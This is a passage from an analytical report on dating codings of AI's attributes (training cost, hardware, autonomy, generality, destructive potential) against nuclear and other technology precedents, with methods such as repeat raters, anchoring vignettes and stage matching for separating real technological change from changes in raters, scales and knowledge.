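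The most expensive training runs that developers had announced by 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at $30 million. Epoch AI, which made these estimates, projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Poleg estimates that costs have grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which would mean about $400 million in July 2026. At that rate, costs would have doubled once a year on average, somewhat slower than the earlier trend. If the slower pace continues, the largest run will cost $1 billion around the end of 2027.

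All of these numbers depend on what the estimator counts. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) gives a much higher cost for GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 chips, at $10,000 each, for about 100 days. The chips alone come to $250 million, and the review puts the hardware as a whole at a few hundred million dollars or more. The $40 million estimate includes only electricity and the share of the hardware's working life that the training run used up. A company that already owns the chips and will use them again faces something like the lower cost. A state starting with nothing has to buy the chips or find someone willing to rent them out, and its situation matters here because Allen and Chan defined cost as what a state or group must spend to acquire a technology. The $250 million is about six times the $40 million, a difference that the trend takes two years to produce.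 Two coders who agree on every fact about GPT-4 could therefore disagree as much as two coders working two years apart.

Neither figure covers the whole cost of development. Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, published by Epoch AI, uses information that became public when the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares. Before the run that produces a named model, companies pay for experiments at various scales, for generating artificial training data and for models they never release. Epoch AI's earlier work attributed 29 to 49 percent of development costs to research staff and only 2 to 6 percent to energy. A rival who learns which ideas worked can presumably skip much of the exploration, which affects how quickly capable models spread.

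### Cheap copies

Models almost as good as the best one were getting cheaper to obtain, even though the best one cost more and more to build. On December 3, 2026, the best model with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that it was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Raschka's comparison included only closed models that customers could already use, so the gap would be larger for any stronger model a company had not released.

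A lag of three to seven months is short compared with the horizon of most forecasts. If a developer spends $400 million on a model with some dangerous ability, and an open-weight model matches it half a year later, that ability costs the first group $400 million and everyone afterwards about the price of the computers needed to run it. Allen and Chan's single cell for cost can't hold both values. A coder today needs one entry for the cost of reaching the frontier and another for the cost of obtaining what the frontier could do a few months earlier. Only the second resembles their "potentially low".

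The split also explains how the AI100 panel can describe frontier development as concentrated among a few American and Chinese actors while capable models are spreading quickly. Even between the two countries' leading models, the gap is small. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the leading American model scores 1,503 on Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and the leading Chinese model scores 1,464.

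A growing number of developers can also do what only the leader could do a short time before. Epoch AI counts models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data estimated to pass 10²⁶ operations. On current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The count covers only notable models that developers have announced, so the true number would be higher. If a coder defines "frontier" by a fixed amount of computing, the category includes one model in early 2025 and many a few years later, whereas a category defined as the best few models of the day stays small and keeps getting more expensive.

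### From code to chips

The physical assets row changed more in character than any other. Allen and Chan's "few if any" was a normal view of AI's physical assets in 2017 and for some years after. Hatz cites Maas (2019) and Chesterman (2021) on how much harder it is to monitor software that is spread out and changes quickly than nuclear materials that an inspector can find and weigh.

In 2021, Daniels and Chang focused on computing power. They treated it as a possible new element of national power, as oil became once engines ran on it, and noted that the United States and its allies held the key inputs for making the most advanced AI chips. By 2024, Sastry and colleagues had made this the basis for policy, arguing that governments can control AI through hardware in a way they cannot through data and algorithms, because chips are tangible and their supply chain is concentrated. Baker had argued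 in 2023 that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than problems inspectors had already solved for nuclear weapons, if the effort focused on things like chips.

The hardware had grown until it was hard to overlook, and researchers had changed what they were looking for. Pruet and colleagues estimate very roughly that the United States now has more than five million AI processors, and Stanford HAI maps the number of data centres in each country. A team spending under $1 million in 2017 left no such trace. Allen and Chan were right that software was easy to hide in 2017, and it is just as easy to hide now. But what they coded as one attribute now looks like two, with a fairly high value for monitoring the training of a frontier model and a low one for monitoring copies of a finished model.

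The value for training could fall again. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, and that the nuclear case has no equivalent to a developer releasing trained weights. Daniels and Chang observe that computing can move between countries more easily than many traded goods because customers can rent it from abroad. An inspector who finds a data centre may therefore still not know whose model is running there. Vermeer adds that controlling hardware may not work if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

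The way AI is now improving creates a more immediate uncertainty. According to the AI100 panel, scaling is running into limits on data and computing, and developers are turning toward reasoning, in which a model does more computing when someone uses it. Computing spread over millions of uses would probably be harder to detect than the same amount in one enormous training run, though it would still need chips.

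### Autonomy and generality

The entries for autonomy use the word in two senses, so they do not lie on one scale. In the first two windows, it refers to machines that move or fire with little human control. Allen and Chan noted that partly autonomous systems had been in military use since at least the Second World War, and the Congressional Research Service described research on self-driving military vehicles. METR instead measures the length of task that a model can finish without help half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. A homing torpedo is autonomous in the older sense but couldn't complete any of METR's tasks. Differences across the row therefore partly reflect a change in the word's meaning.

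Within the newest window, the scale is consistent enough to show real and very fast change. METR reports that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks by November 2026. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, rose from about 5 percent in 2024 to 66.3 percent in 2025, close to the human level of 72.35 percent. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have checkable answers, so a model with a 27-hour horizon on them may manage much less in messier work. Still, two careful coders describing "AI in the mid-2020s", one in early 2025 and the other in late 2026, should have entered very different values.

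One likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models in autumn 2024. Pruet and colleagues describe an immediate jump on many difficult problems once models could work longer on a question before answering. They also point out that this makes the systems harder to rate, because a task that is impossible for a model at low effort may be achievable with enough computing. A model's capability now depends on how much computing its user is willing to pay for.

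The wording used to code generality stayed almost the same while the technology changed. In 2019, Maas already argued that competition over AI as a whole was not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. At that time, the generality could come from many specialized systems, such as one for recognizing images and another for playing Go. Pruet and colleagues describe the shift after 2016 from such narrow systems to language models, and they write that a single model now handles conversation, programming, translation, some advanced mathematics and strategic reasoning. Their account dates from 2026, so it can't fill the empty cell for 2015 to 2017, but it suggests what a coder might have entered there.

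This difference affects which precedents fit. Hatz describes arms control proposals that would limit specific, well-defined military capabilities, and Hickey (2024) concludes from a Cold War missile treaty that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. Inspectors can do this, at least in principle, when the targeting system and the translation system are separate products. They have much less evidence to work from when the same model can do both jobs.

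### Destructive potential

Allen and Chan rated AI's destructive potential as high, and a coder in 2026 might well do the same on different evidence. They based their rating partly on superintelligence, which did not exist. The AI100 panel could cite military AI in current wars and cybersecurity as a major area of abuse, and concluded that risks once regarded as science fiction were emerging. Stanford HAI counts a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. This is weak evidence that individual systems became more dangerous, since far more people were using AI and watching for problems.

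A coding can thus become better supported without changing. The value has probably risen a good deal since 2017 for deployed systems taken alone, but it may hardly have changed for transformative AI, because the case for it still rests mostly on argument.

Frontier systems lie in between. Pruet and colleagues judge that either AI is not yet capable enough to change the foundations of a nation's power or nobody has found the right way to use it. They give an example of how it could have an indirect effect. If AI makes research on undersea sensing go ten times faster by 2030, the field would have made a century's progress by 2040, and the missile submarines now on order, which deter attack because nobody can find them, might no longer be safe. A coder who counts only harm done by the technology itself as destructive potential would leave this example out, while including the effects on other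 weapons would lead to a much higher value.

### The rows that barely moved

The dual-use row is the most stable. Every author who addresses it, from Allen and Chan to Vermeer, treats AI as having both military and civilian uses, whatever the target. A forecaster can probably keep that value for several years with little risk.

The coding for private control looks nearly as stable since 2021, but the first cell is empty, so a longer comparison is impossible. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe noted the prominence of non-state actors in AI, and Daniels and Chang suggested that the United States government might do better to use commercial cloud computing for some AI than its own supercomputers, which it had built for other purposes. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable frontier models of 2025, and Stanford HAI puts American investment in AI that year at $285.88 billion. If the coding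 changes, governments will probably be the cause, since the AI100 panel observes that states increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security.

Disagreement about AI's risks has persisted as the technology has changed. Hatz cites Chesterman's 2021 observation that the world had no consensus on AI comparable to its reaction after Hiroshima, and finds the same point in two 2024 works. Vermeer contrasts AI with early genetic engineering, whose researchers broadly agreed that the dangers were real and mostly kept to a voluntary pause. In 2023, a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause on large AI experiments, but even many of the signatories ignored the call. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security experts for their 2026 paper and found nobody confident of the best course. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, described decision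 makers caught between claims that AI "will end the human race" and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

The subject of the disagreement has changed, however. After the 2021 AI100 report, panel chair Michael Littman told a student newspaper that public discussion had turned from excitement about AI to whether people were using it fairly and ethically (*AI100 report hones in on latest social ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, The Brown Daily Herald, 2021). The 2026 panel kept those concerns and added cyberattacks, war and the loss of trust in photographs and recordings. Since AI100 recruits a new panel for each report, some of the difference may come from the change in members. A coder could enter "low agreement" in both years and miss that the subject had changed.

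### A moving choice of nuclear history

Changes in AI may also affect which part of a precedent looks relevant. According to Hatz's review of 43 works, early studies tended to examine the 1940s, when governments made their first uncertain attempts at nuclear control. More recent ones often treat AI as a strategically important dual-use technology and compare it with later nuclear developments, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the non-proliferation treaty and arms control between the superpowers. Hatz suggests that this change reflects AI's rapid development, and that "the most relevant analogy might shift faster than the research cycle".

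The idea is plausible because some of the rows changed so fast. Over a two-year study, METR's time horizon would grow about a hundredfold at its current pace, and the cost of a frontier training run would rise about sixfold at the rate measured in 2024. A lesson that assumed small teams with no visible equipment would have been hard to apply by the time it was published.

The literature does not fit that explanation neatly, however. Two of the studies Hatz calls "early", by Zaidi and Dafoe and by Ord, date from 2021 and 2022, so the change she describes took place within a few years. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz lists among the more recent authors, explicitly revive an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues returned to the failure of the Baruch Plan in 2025. Pruet and colleagues, writing in 2026 about the most advanced systems,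 think the closest historical analogue may be the first years of the Cold War.

Politics may also explain part of the shift. Hatz notes that studies of domestic safety regulation, which draw on the rules for nuclear power plants, are relatively new, and suggests that the European Union's AI Act and the new national AI safety institutes may have created demand for them. If so, scholars turned to reactor regulation because governments had begun to regulate AI, whether or not AI had come to resemble a reactor. The return to the late 1940s also fits this explanation. Governments have started to write domestic safety rules, but the AI100 panel still finds little international consensus, so an author seeking a precedent for an agreement between rival powers has reason to look at the years before the nuclear treaties existed.

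## Did the technology change, or the people and questions used to rate it?

The dated table of codings compares different authors, many of whom had different systems in mind, so some of its columns would differ even if AI had stood still. Five things can produce a gap between two codings of AI:

- The technology changed. AI became cheaper, say, or harder to monitor.
- The definition of the target changed. One coder described chatbots and the other a future general system.
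- The panel changed. Different people did the rating, and some are more optimistic than others.
- The rating scale changed. The answer options were different, or someone combined the answers by a different rule.
- The raters learned something, possibly something that was already true at the earlier date.

As bookkeeping, one can write:

observed change = technology + target + panel + scale + knowledge

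Anyone who wants to project AI's row forward needs the technology term alone, since the others don't measure where AI is heading. It is easy to mistake the knowledge term for the technology term. For example, the higher codings of AI's physical assets in recent years partly reflect the growth of the hardware. But training already ran on physical machines in 2017, so a coder should raise the 2017 score too.

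Researchers usually can't fill in all five terms, but a study that keeps the same raters or the same questions removes at least one.

### Rated literacy, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 and again in 2021, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked computer scientists to rate AI on the same 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions from its Survey of Adult Skills, a test for people aged 16 to 65. The easy literacy questions require finding a fact in a short text, while the hard ones require drawing inferences from long texts with misleading details. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) compares the two sets of ratings.

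Eleven experts rated the literacy questions in each round, and six took part in both. They had to imagine a research team with a year and $1 million to adapt current techniques to the test. The OECD counted a question as solvable if most of the experts who gave a definite answer thought AI could do it. The share of literacy questions counted as solvable rose from 55 percent to 80 percent.

The answer scale changed between 2016 and 2021. In 2016 the experts answered yes, maybe or no, while in 2021 they stated their confidence as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, and the OECD counted the two lowest answers as no and the two highest as yes. An expert who thought AI would probably manage a question might have chosen "maybe" in 2016 and 75 percent in 2021, which would raise AI's score even though the expert's opinion hadn't changed. The new scale probably had little effect on the literacy results.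 About 40 percent of the literacy questions drew three or more uncertain answers in both rounds, and AI's score still rises if every "maybe" counts as half a yes.

The change of panel seems to have hidden some of the rise. Going by the six repeat raters alone, AI's success rose from 48 percent to 85 percent, a gain of 37 points instead of 25. Repeat raters are useful because, if a rating is the sum of what AI can do and the rater's personal leaning, subtracting the same person's two ratings cancels the leaning.

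Comparing ratings from the same people works only if their leanings stay the same. Five of the six raters scored AI higher in 2021, but Vasile Rus scored it lower. Rus explained that in 2021 he had imagined a more general system, one that would handle literacy tasks as flexibly as people do, and that he hadn't become more pessimistic about the technology. His two ratings were therefore of different kinds of system.

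The statistical evidence is weaker than a jump from 55 to 80 suggests. The OECD compared the experts' average ratings in the two rounds and called the increase significant, with t(20) = 1.5 and p = 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value is also one-sided, meaning it tests only for a rise. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.15. For the six repeat raters, the OECD reports t(5) = 2 and a one-sided p = 0.05, and the two-sided value is about 0.10.

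The headline figure looks stronger because majority voting magnifies small shifts in opinion. If 11 experts give definite answers and the number saying yes rises from five to six, the question's rating changes from unsolvable to solvable. A modest change in average opinion can therefore change the ratings of many questions at once.

Most of the literacy rise was probably still real. Language models pretrained on very large amounts of text arrived in 2018 and raised scores on the field's own reading tests, which is evidence from outside the ratings. The size of the rise is much less certain, and a forecaster who extrapolated five points a year from these two rounds would be relying heavily on ratings from 16 people.

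### Why rated numeracy fell

AI's rated success on the numeracy test fell from 80 percent to 66 percent. The technology can't have caused this, because researchers in 2021 still had the techniques available in 2016, so the best system anyone could build for the test can't have become worse. The other four terms must account for the whole 14-point fall, and for more if AI improved.

The repeat raters' results again differ from those of the full panels. The table shows the percentage of questions that most experts thought AI could answer, with level 4 and above the hardest.

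| Questions | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | Six repeat raters, 2016 | Six repeat raters, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy, level 3 | 48 | 68 | 33 | 76 |
| Literacy, level 4 and above | 20 | 70 | 22 | 78 |
| Numeracy, level 3 | 82 | 63 | 54 | 93 |
| Numeracy, level 4 and above | 75 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

In numeracy, the full panels' ratings and the repeat raters' ratings moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2021. The three experts most sceptical about AI's numeracy in 2016 all returned in 2021, while the experts who left had been quite optimistic. Several of the newcomers rated AI very low.

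One person's rating can change the average substantially. The six repeat raters' average rose from about 58 percent to 67 percent, but without Rus it would have risen from 56 percent to about 80 percent. Rus was again picturing a more general system, and his rating dropped from 70 percent to 2 percent. A paired test on all six raters shows no significant change (t(5) = 0.49, p = 0.65), because the drop that came from Rus's new idea of the target offsets most of the others' increases.

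Like Rus, others were thinking about a general system. The 2021 instructions asked the experts to imagine a single system for the whole numeracy test, whose questions include photographs, maps, graphs and tables. Some experts still treated each question as a separate problem for a narrow tool and gave high ratings, while others pictured one system that could reason mathematically about all the questions and gave low ratings.

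Answering one question, for example, requires reading a salesperson's mileage log and calculating how much the company owes for the last trip, which takes one multiplication and one addition. Some experts thought a system trained on enough similar tables could do it. Others agreed but doubted that anyone could combine solutions to all the questions in one system, so they rated this question low as well.

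Five experts gave AI average scores between 0 and 20 percent, and four gave it between 80 and 100 percent. The overall figure of 66 percent reflects neither group's view. But the OECD found that the two groups largely agreed about the technology. Both thought a collection of narrow tools could pass the test and that general mathematical ability was out of reach. The experts might have nearly agreed on each of these targets if they had been asked about them separately.

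Opinion was so divided that a single vote decided many questions. The average majority shrank from 74 percent of the experts in 2016 to 62 percent in 2021. The steepest fall, 35 points on the hardest questions, is the least informative because there were only six such questions and the OECD left out any without a majority. The drop from 75 to 40 percent must therefore be from three out of four to two out of five, so the number of hard questions that AI could supposedly answer fell by only one.

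The raters' knowledge had changed too. In 2016, about half of the numeracy questions received three or more uncertain answers, compared with 18 percent in 2021. The OECD suggests that the 2016 experts overestimated AI because there was so little research on such problems. If so, the 2016 coding was mistaken and should be corrected rather than used as the start of a trend line.

The OECD tried to settle the disagreement by asking four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate AI in September 2022. They received more sample questions and had to describe the one system they were rating. They found the task clear, but their ratings still diverged, this time over which date's technology to rate. New models for mathematical problems, such as Google's Minerva, had appeared within the past year, and three of the specialists reasoned that the imagined team would probably succeed within its year.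 The fourth rated only the techniques that already existed and gave much lower scores. All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the test but soon would.

Because AI was changing quickly, allowing a year for engineering led some raters to forecast its capabilities while others rated current technology. The allowance would have made little difference in a slower field. The published "2021" score also combines 11 ratings from 2021 with four from September 2022, after what the OECD calls major steps in the field.

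### A revised forecast of AI in 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids several of these problems by asking the same people the same question. Its first three surveys drew 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy organisations. They also drew 60 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

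The first survey, in summer 2025, included a question much like a coding. Respondents forecast how AI's effect on society by the end of 2040 would rank beside past technologies, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the one for earthquakes. They divided their probability among levels 5 to 10. Level 5 is for something like a leading brand of windshield wipers, level 7 for credit cards, level 8 for electricity, and level 10 for an event like the rise of humans.

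The panel was asked the question again in April and May 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

Respondents could use only the top half of the ten-point scale, so a rise of 0.20 is larger than it looks. The scale is also roughly logarithmic. If each level stood for ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.20 would mean about 60 percent more impact. This is a loose reading, because there is no unit for measuring the impact of a technology such as electricity.

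In the literacy case, the OECD's experts judged what a team could build with the techniques of the time, whereas the panel forecast how important AI would be in 2040, 14 years away. The people and the target date stayed the same between the panel's two surveys, and the AI of 2040 couldn't have become more important because it doesn't exist yet. The increase is therefore a revised forecast and belongs almost entirely under knowledge.

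A forecaster should record the difference between the two answers as a change of opinion. Both answers describe the technology of 2040, so they have the same *as-of date*. They belong to different *vintages*, which are sets of codings preserved as they were originally made. Plotting 7.86 at 2025 and 8.06 at 2026 and joining them with a line would treat a change of opinion as a change in AI.

Progress in AI did shape the opinions, and even people answering the same survey had different information depending on when they responded. When the 2026 survey opened on April 20, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time took a skilled human about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who answered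 in April didn't know that most of the progress expected for the year had already happened.

Some individual forecasts also changed more than the mean, which moved only slightly. Of the 264 people, 15 percent raised their expected level by more than one point and 11 percent lowered it by that much. All 264 had lived through the same nine months of news, so the news alone didn't determine how they revised. Among the matched experts, the share who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome grew from 38 percent to 53 percent.

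Two of the other terms may not be exactly zero. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves. Comparing each person with their own earlier answer removes differences in their starting answers, but the experts who left might have revised differently from those who stayed. The scale may also have shifted. The 2025 paper illustrates level 9 with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, while the 2026 summary uses agriculture. Someone who ranks agriculture above the printing press would need to expect more from AI in 2026 to give it the same level. Any such shift would have made the measured rise too small.

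### Allen and Chan against Maas

Sometimes two codings of AI are so close together that the time between them can explain little of the difference. In 2017 Allen and Chan called the complexity of AI potentially low. A year later Matthijs Maas compared AI with nuclear weapons, and Vermeer cites that work for the claim that both require an "extremely high threshold" of technology and expertise.

AI was changing quickly in 2017 and 2018, but it did not go from something a small team could master to something comparable to a nuclear programme. The most likely explanation is that Allen and Chan had different systems in mind from Maas. Allen and Chan were thinking of what small teams could do with available software. Maas was writing about the governance of military AI, where the relevant system might be one that a state would trust in battle, and building such a system takes much more than downloading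 code.

A difference in word use is less likely to be the main cause. Nearly everyone would put nuclear weapons near the top of any scale of complexity, so they provide a fixed point. Maas places AI next to them, while a rating of "potentially low" puts it far below. One author using "high" more freely than the other wouldn't change AI's position relative to nuclear weapons.

Each coding also comes from a single source, so readers can't tell how much it reflects the author's general leaning and how much it reflects the choice of what to rate. If Maas had also rated the software that Allen and Chan had in mind, and Allen and Chan had rated military AI, comparing their ratings would show whether they disagreed about the facts.

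Vermeer (2024) cites a 2018 judgment for the rating "extremely high threshold." A coder filling in a dated table could easily enter it under 2024. Compared with Allen and Chan's rating, it would then look like evidence that AI had become much more complex in seven years. Frontier AI did become far more expensive over that period, so the false trend would be plausible enough to escape notice. Coders should date each value by the source that first made the judgment and the technology it describes.

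### Separating the five terms

Keeping some of the raters from one round to the next is the easiest precaution, but six are too few when one of them can reverse the result. A rater who returns in 2026 can also rate the AI of 2021 again, after rating the AI of 2026. Suppose the rater gave AI 0.2 for ease of monitoring in 2021, now gives it 0.6, and thinks 0.4 would have been right in 2021. Half of the apparent increase is then a change in AI, and half is a correction of the earlier rating. Hindsight will affect the second rating of 2021, so the original 0.2 should stay on record.

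Fixed items, such as the OECD's test questions, keep raters from substituting a different question, but they have drawbacks when the test was written for people. One numeracy item asks how many bottles are in a packaged set. Adults find it easy, and machines could do the arithmetic easily, but the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this item because the packaging hid many of the bottles. The item was a misleading measure of numeracy because it mostly tested vision.

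Fixed test questions also stop measuring progress once AI can answer them all. AI already scored 100 percent on the easiest literacy questions in 2016, and the 2021 experts expected it to solve both full tests by 2026. The OECD's later capability indicators cover a wider range of abilities. Attributes such as cost or destructive potential have no ready-made test, so coders have to agree on what the points of the scale mean.

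Survey researchers have a method for that problem. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed it in 2004, after noticing that people in different countries use the same answer options differently. In their main example, respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a long-ruling party from power. The researchers also asked everyone to rate short descriptions of imaginary people with different amounts of political influence, called *anchoring vignettes*. Many of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of the least influential person described, and adjusting for the vignette ratings reversed the ranking of the two countries.

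The method would work in the same way for coding AI. Before rating AI's cost, every coder would rate a few described cases, such as these:

- Five graduate students can build the system in six months for $50,000.
- A company needs several hundred specialists and $100 million.
- A national programme needs ten years and $20 billion.

Suppose one coder gives the three cases 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives AI 0.5. Another gives them 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, and gives AI 0.7. Their scores for AI differ by 0.2, but both gave it the same score as the company, so they agree about AI and use the scale differently. If they had rated the cases identically and AI differently, they would disagree because of the target or what they knew, and they could discuss it.

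The simplest correction is to discard the raw scores and keep only AI's position relative to the cases. With three cases in the expected order, there are seven possible positions: below all of them, level with one of the three, in one of the two gaps between them, or above them all. This is coarser than a score with two decimals, but probably closer to what a coder knows.

King's method assumes that coders apply the same standards to the vignettes as to AI, and that they all understand the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption needs checking when ratings are made years apart. A $100 million project may have sounded enormous to an AI researcher in 2017 and ordinary in 2026. The vignettes should detect that shift in standards, but they can do so only if coders in both years picture the same amount of money and work, so the vignettes should state a price year. Vignettes also can't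 show which AI a coder has in mind, so the AI being rated still needs its own written description.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, combines vignettes with overlapping coders on a large scale. It asks experts to rate topics such as press freedom in countries around the world, usually aiming for at least five experts per country. An expert on Norway and an expert on Nigeria might both answer "3" and mean different things. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to also rate other countries, and a statistical model uses the shared cases to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is. The link between two countries' groups of experts is more secure when several people, rather than one, have rated both countries.

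Coders of AI can create the same kind of overlap across dates and technologies. The 1945 atomic bomb is a particularly useful shared case because what it took to build is the same in a 2021 coding round as in a 2026 one. If a coder's score for the cost of that bomb drops from 0.9 to 0.7 between rounds and no new historical evidence has appeared, the coder is using the scale differently. The coder may, for instance, have started to reserve the highest scores for future AI projects. The same coder's scores for AI in those two rounds are then not directly comparable.

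## At what point in their history should past technologies be coded?

The comparison technologies also changed over time, so their rows need dates as much as AI's does. Vermeer's entry for the internet's barriers to entry, "decreasing over time," covers several decades, while the entries for genetic engineering describe a single moment. In 1975, about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California to set rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Vermeer enters "no" for whether genetic engineering is dual use, but warns in a footnote that the technology and the threat have changed since that meeting.

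Allen and Chan's Belfer Center report takes its values for different technologies from different stages of their histories. It cites the cost of fighter aircraft in 1945 for aerospace and costs over decades for nuclear weapons, but for biotech it describes the expertise needed "at first". It also counts biotech as a military technology, which seems to contradict Vermeer's "no". The two differ partly in date and partly in scope, since Vermeer deliberately leaves out biological weapons.

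The date chosen affects the outcome as well as the codings. If the question is whether governments will agree within ten years on a treaty limiting who may have a weapon, the answer for nuclear weapons is no as of 1946 but yes as of 1960, because of the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. For genetic engineering, the later outcome is less encouraging. By Vermeer's account, researchers kept to their pause before Asilomar, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos edited with CRISPR-Cas9, a newer and more precise tool, in violation of Chinese regulations and despite public appeals from other scientists. By then the field had more commercial interests, and its members disagreed about ethics. AI today resembles that later field more than the small community of 1975, so a forecaster who cites only Asilomar leaves out the less encouraging evidence.

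### Start, maturity or AI's present stage

A coder can describe each past technology at its start, at its maturity, or at the stage that AI has reached.

Coding a technology as it was at the start puts the coder in roughly the position of people deciding about AI now, who don't know how things will turn out. But there may be little to code. Vermeer uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to see while it is new and easy to change, and it is hard to change once they are clear. The internet's early developers worried about privacy and information security, but hardly anyone foresaw risks to human safety or national security. A coder working only from what people knew in 1974, when the internet's basic protocol appeared in print, would give it a low score for destructive potential. Encryption would get a misleading score for dual use,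 because governments were almost its only users before the 1970s, but by the 1990s banks, online shops and hospitals needed it.

Much better evidence is available once a technology is mature, but by then many of the outcomes have already happened. Nuclear programmes are easier to monitor today partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has spent decades building up inspections. A forecaster asking whether AI inspections will ever exist shouldn't use a value that already includes the effect of nuclear inspections. AI in 2026 is also not mature by most accounts, so coding past technologies at maturity would compare them with AI at a different stage of development.

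*Stage matching* avoids this by comparing technologies at similar points in their development, whatever the calendar year. It requires a way to measure how far along each technology is.

### The dynamo and the computer

The best-known example comes from the economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s, economists could not understand why measured productivity was growing slowly while computers spread through offices. David (1990) answered in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that electricity had gone through the same phase. An earlier version, *Computer and Dynamo*, calls both technologies "general purpose engines", meaning that many industries could reorganize around them.

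David compared computers in 1990 with electricity in 1900. The first memory chips and microprocessors were about twenty years old in 1990, as the light bulb and the first power stations were in 1900. The two technologies had also spread to a limited and roughly similar extent. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, and about 10 percent of businesses used computers in 1990. An observer in 1900 would have seen little effect of electricity on business efficiency, so the absence of an effect from computers in the statistics in 1990 did not prove that computers were unimportant.

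The delay came from the way factories were built. In the History News Network's account of David's argument, a steam-powered factory ran all its machines by belts from one huge engine, and owners stacked the floors around it. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to redesign the building and the flow of work. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900, but by 1929 electric motors supplied about 78 percent. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) shows American manufacturing productivity accelerating markedly only after the First World War.

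A coder recording how much electricity had changed industry should therefore enter a low value for 1900 and a high one for 1929, so each row for electricity needs a date.

The match between electricity and computers was good but not exact. Electricity's share of factory power reached about half around 1920, and productivity surged at about the same time. Adding ninety years would put the computer's surge around 2010, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. David was right that a delayed gain was plausible, but a date predicted from the comparison would have been about fifteen years too late.

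### Three clocks for AI

David's comparison worked as well as it did partly because 1990 was close to 1900 both in years since the key inventions and in how widely people used the technology. For AI, these two measures give very different results.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, counted years since each technology's first mass-market product. They dated personal computers from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from 1995, when the American government opened it fully to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT in November 2022. They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on earlier government questions about computers. Nearly 40 percent used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's launch. Personal computers had reached 20 percent in their third year and 70 percent in their twenty-second. The internet had reached 20 percent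 in its second year and 60 percent in its seventh.

Measured this way, AI spread faster than either earlier technology, but the measure depends on the starting dates, which Bick and colleagues say they chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They point out that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were already on sale in 1977. Starting there would make the spread of computers look even slower.

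The same researchers now publish a quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, in which the share of users rose from 44.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Measuring AI's age by that share gives a different answer than counting years. The table also counts each technology's age from the research behind it. For AI, that could mean starting in 1956, in the decade when Vermeer says it became a serious field, or in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The table counts the internet's age from its 1974 protocol and the computer's from the microprocessor, around 1970.

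| Clock | AI's reading in 2026 | Matching year for the internet | Matching year for computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since early research, AI from 1956 | 70 | 2044 | 2040 |
| Years since early research, AI from 2017 | 9 | 1983 | 1979 |
| Years since first mass-market product | 3.5 | 1998 | 1985 |
| Share of people using it | 62 percent | about 2002 | about 2000 |

The 2000 match for computers assumes a steady rise between the survey's early and late figures. The clock that starts in 1956 is useless here because it matches AI to future years. The others look reasonable, but they lead to different codings. In 1983 the internet's forerunners were networks that the American government funded and researchers used. By 1998 private companies ran the main network. Companies also build nearly all frontier AI models, so AI and the internet look similar on private control if the match is 1998,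 but very different if it is 1983.

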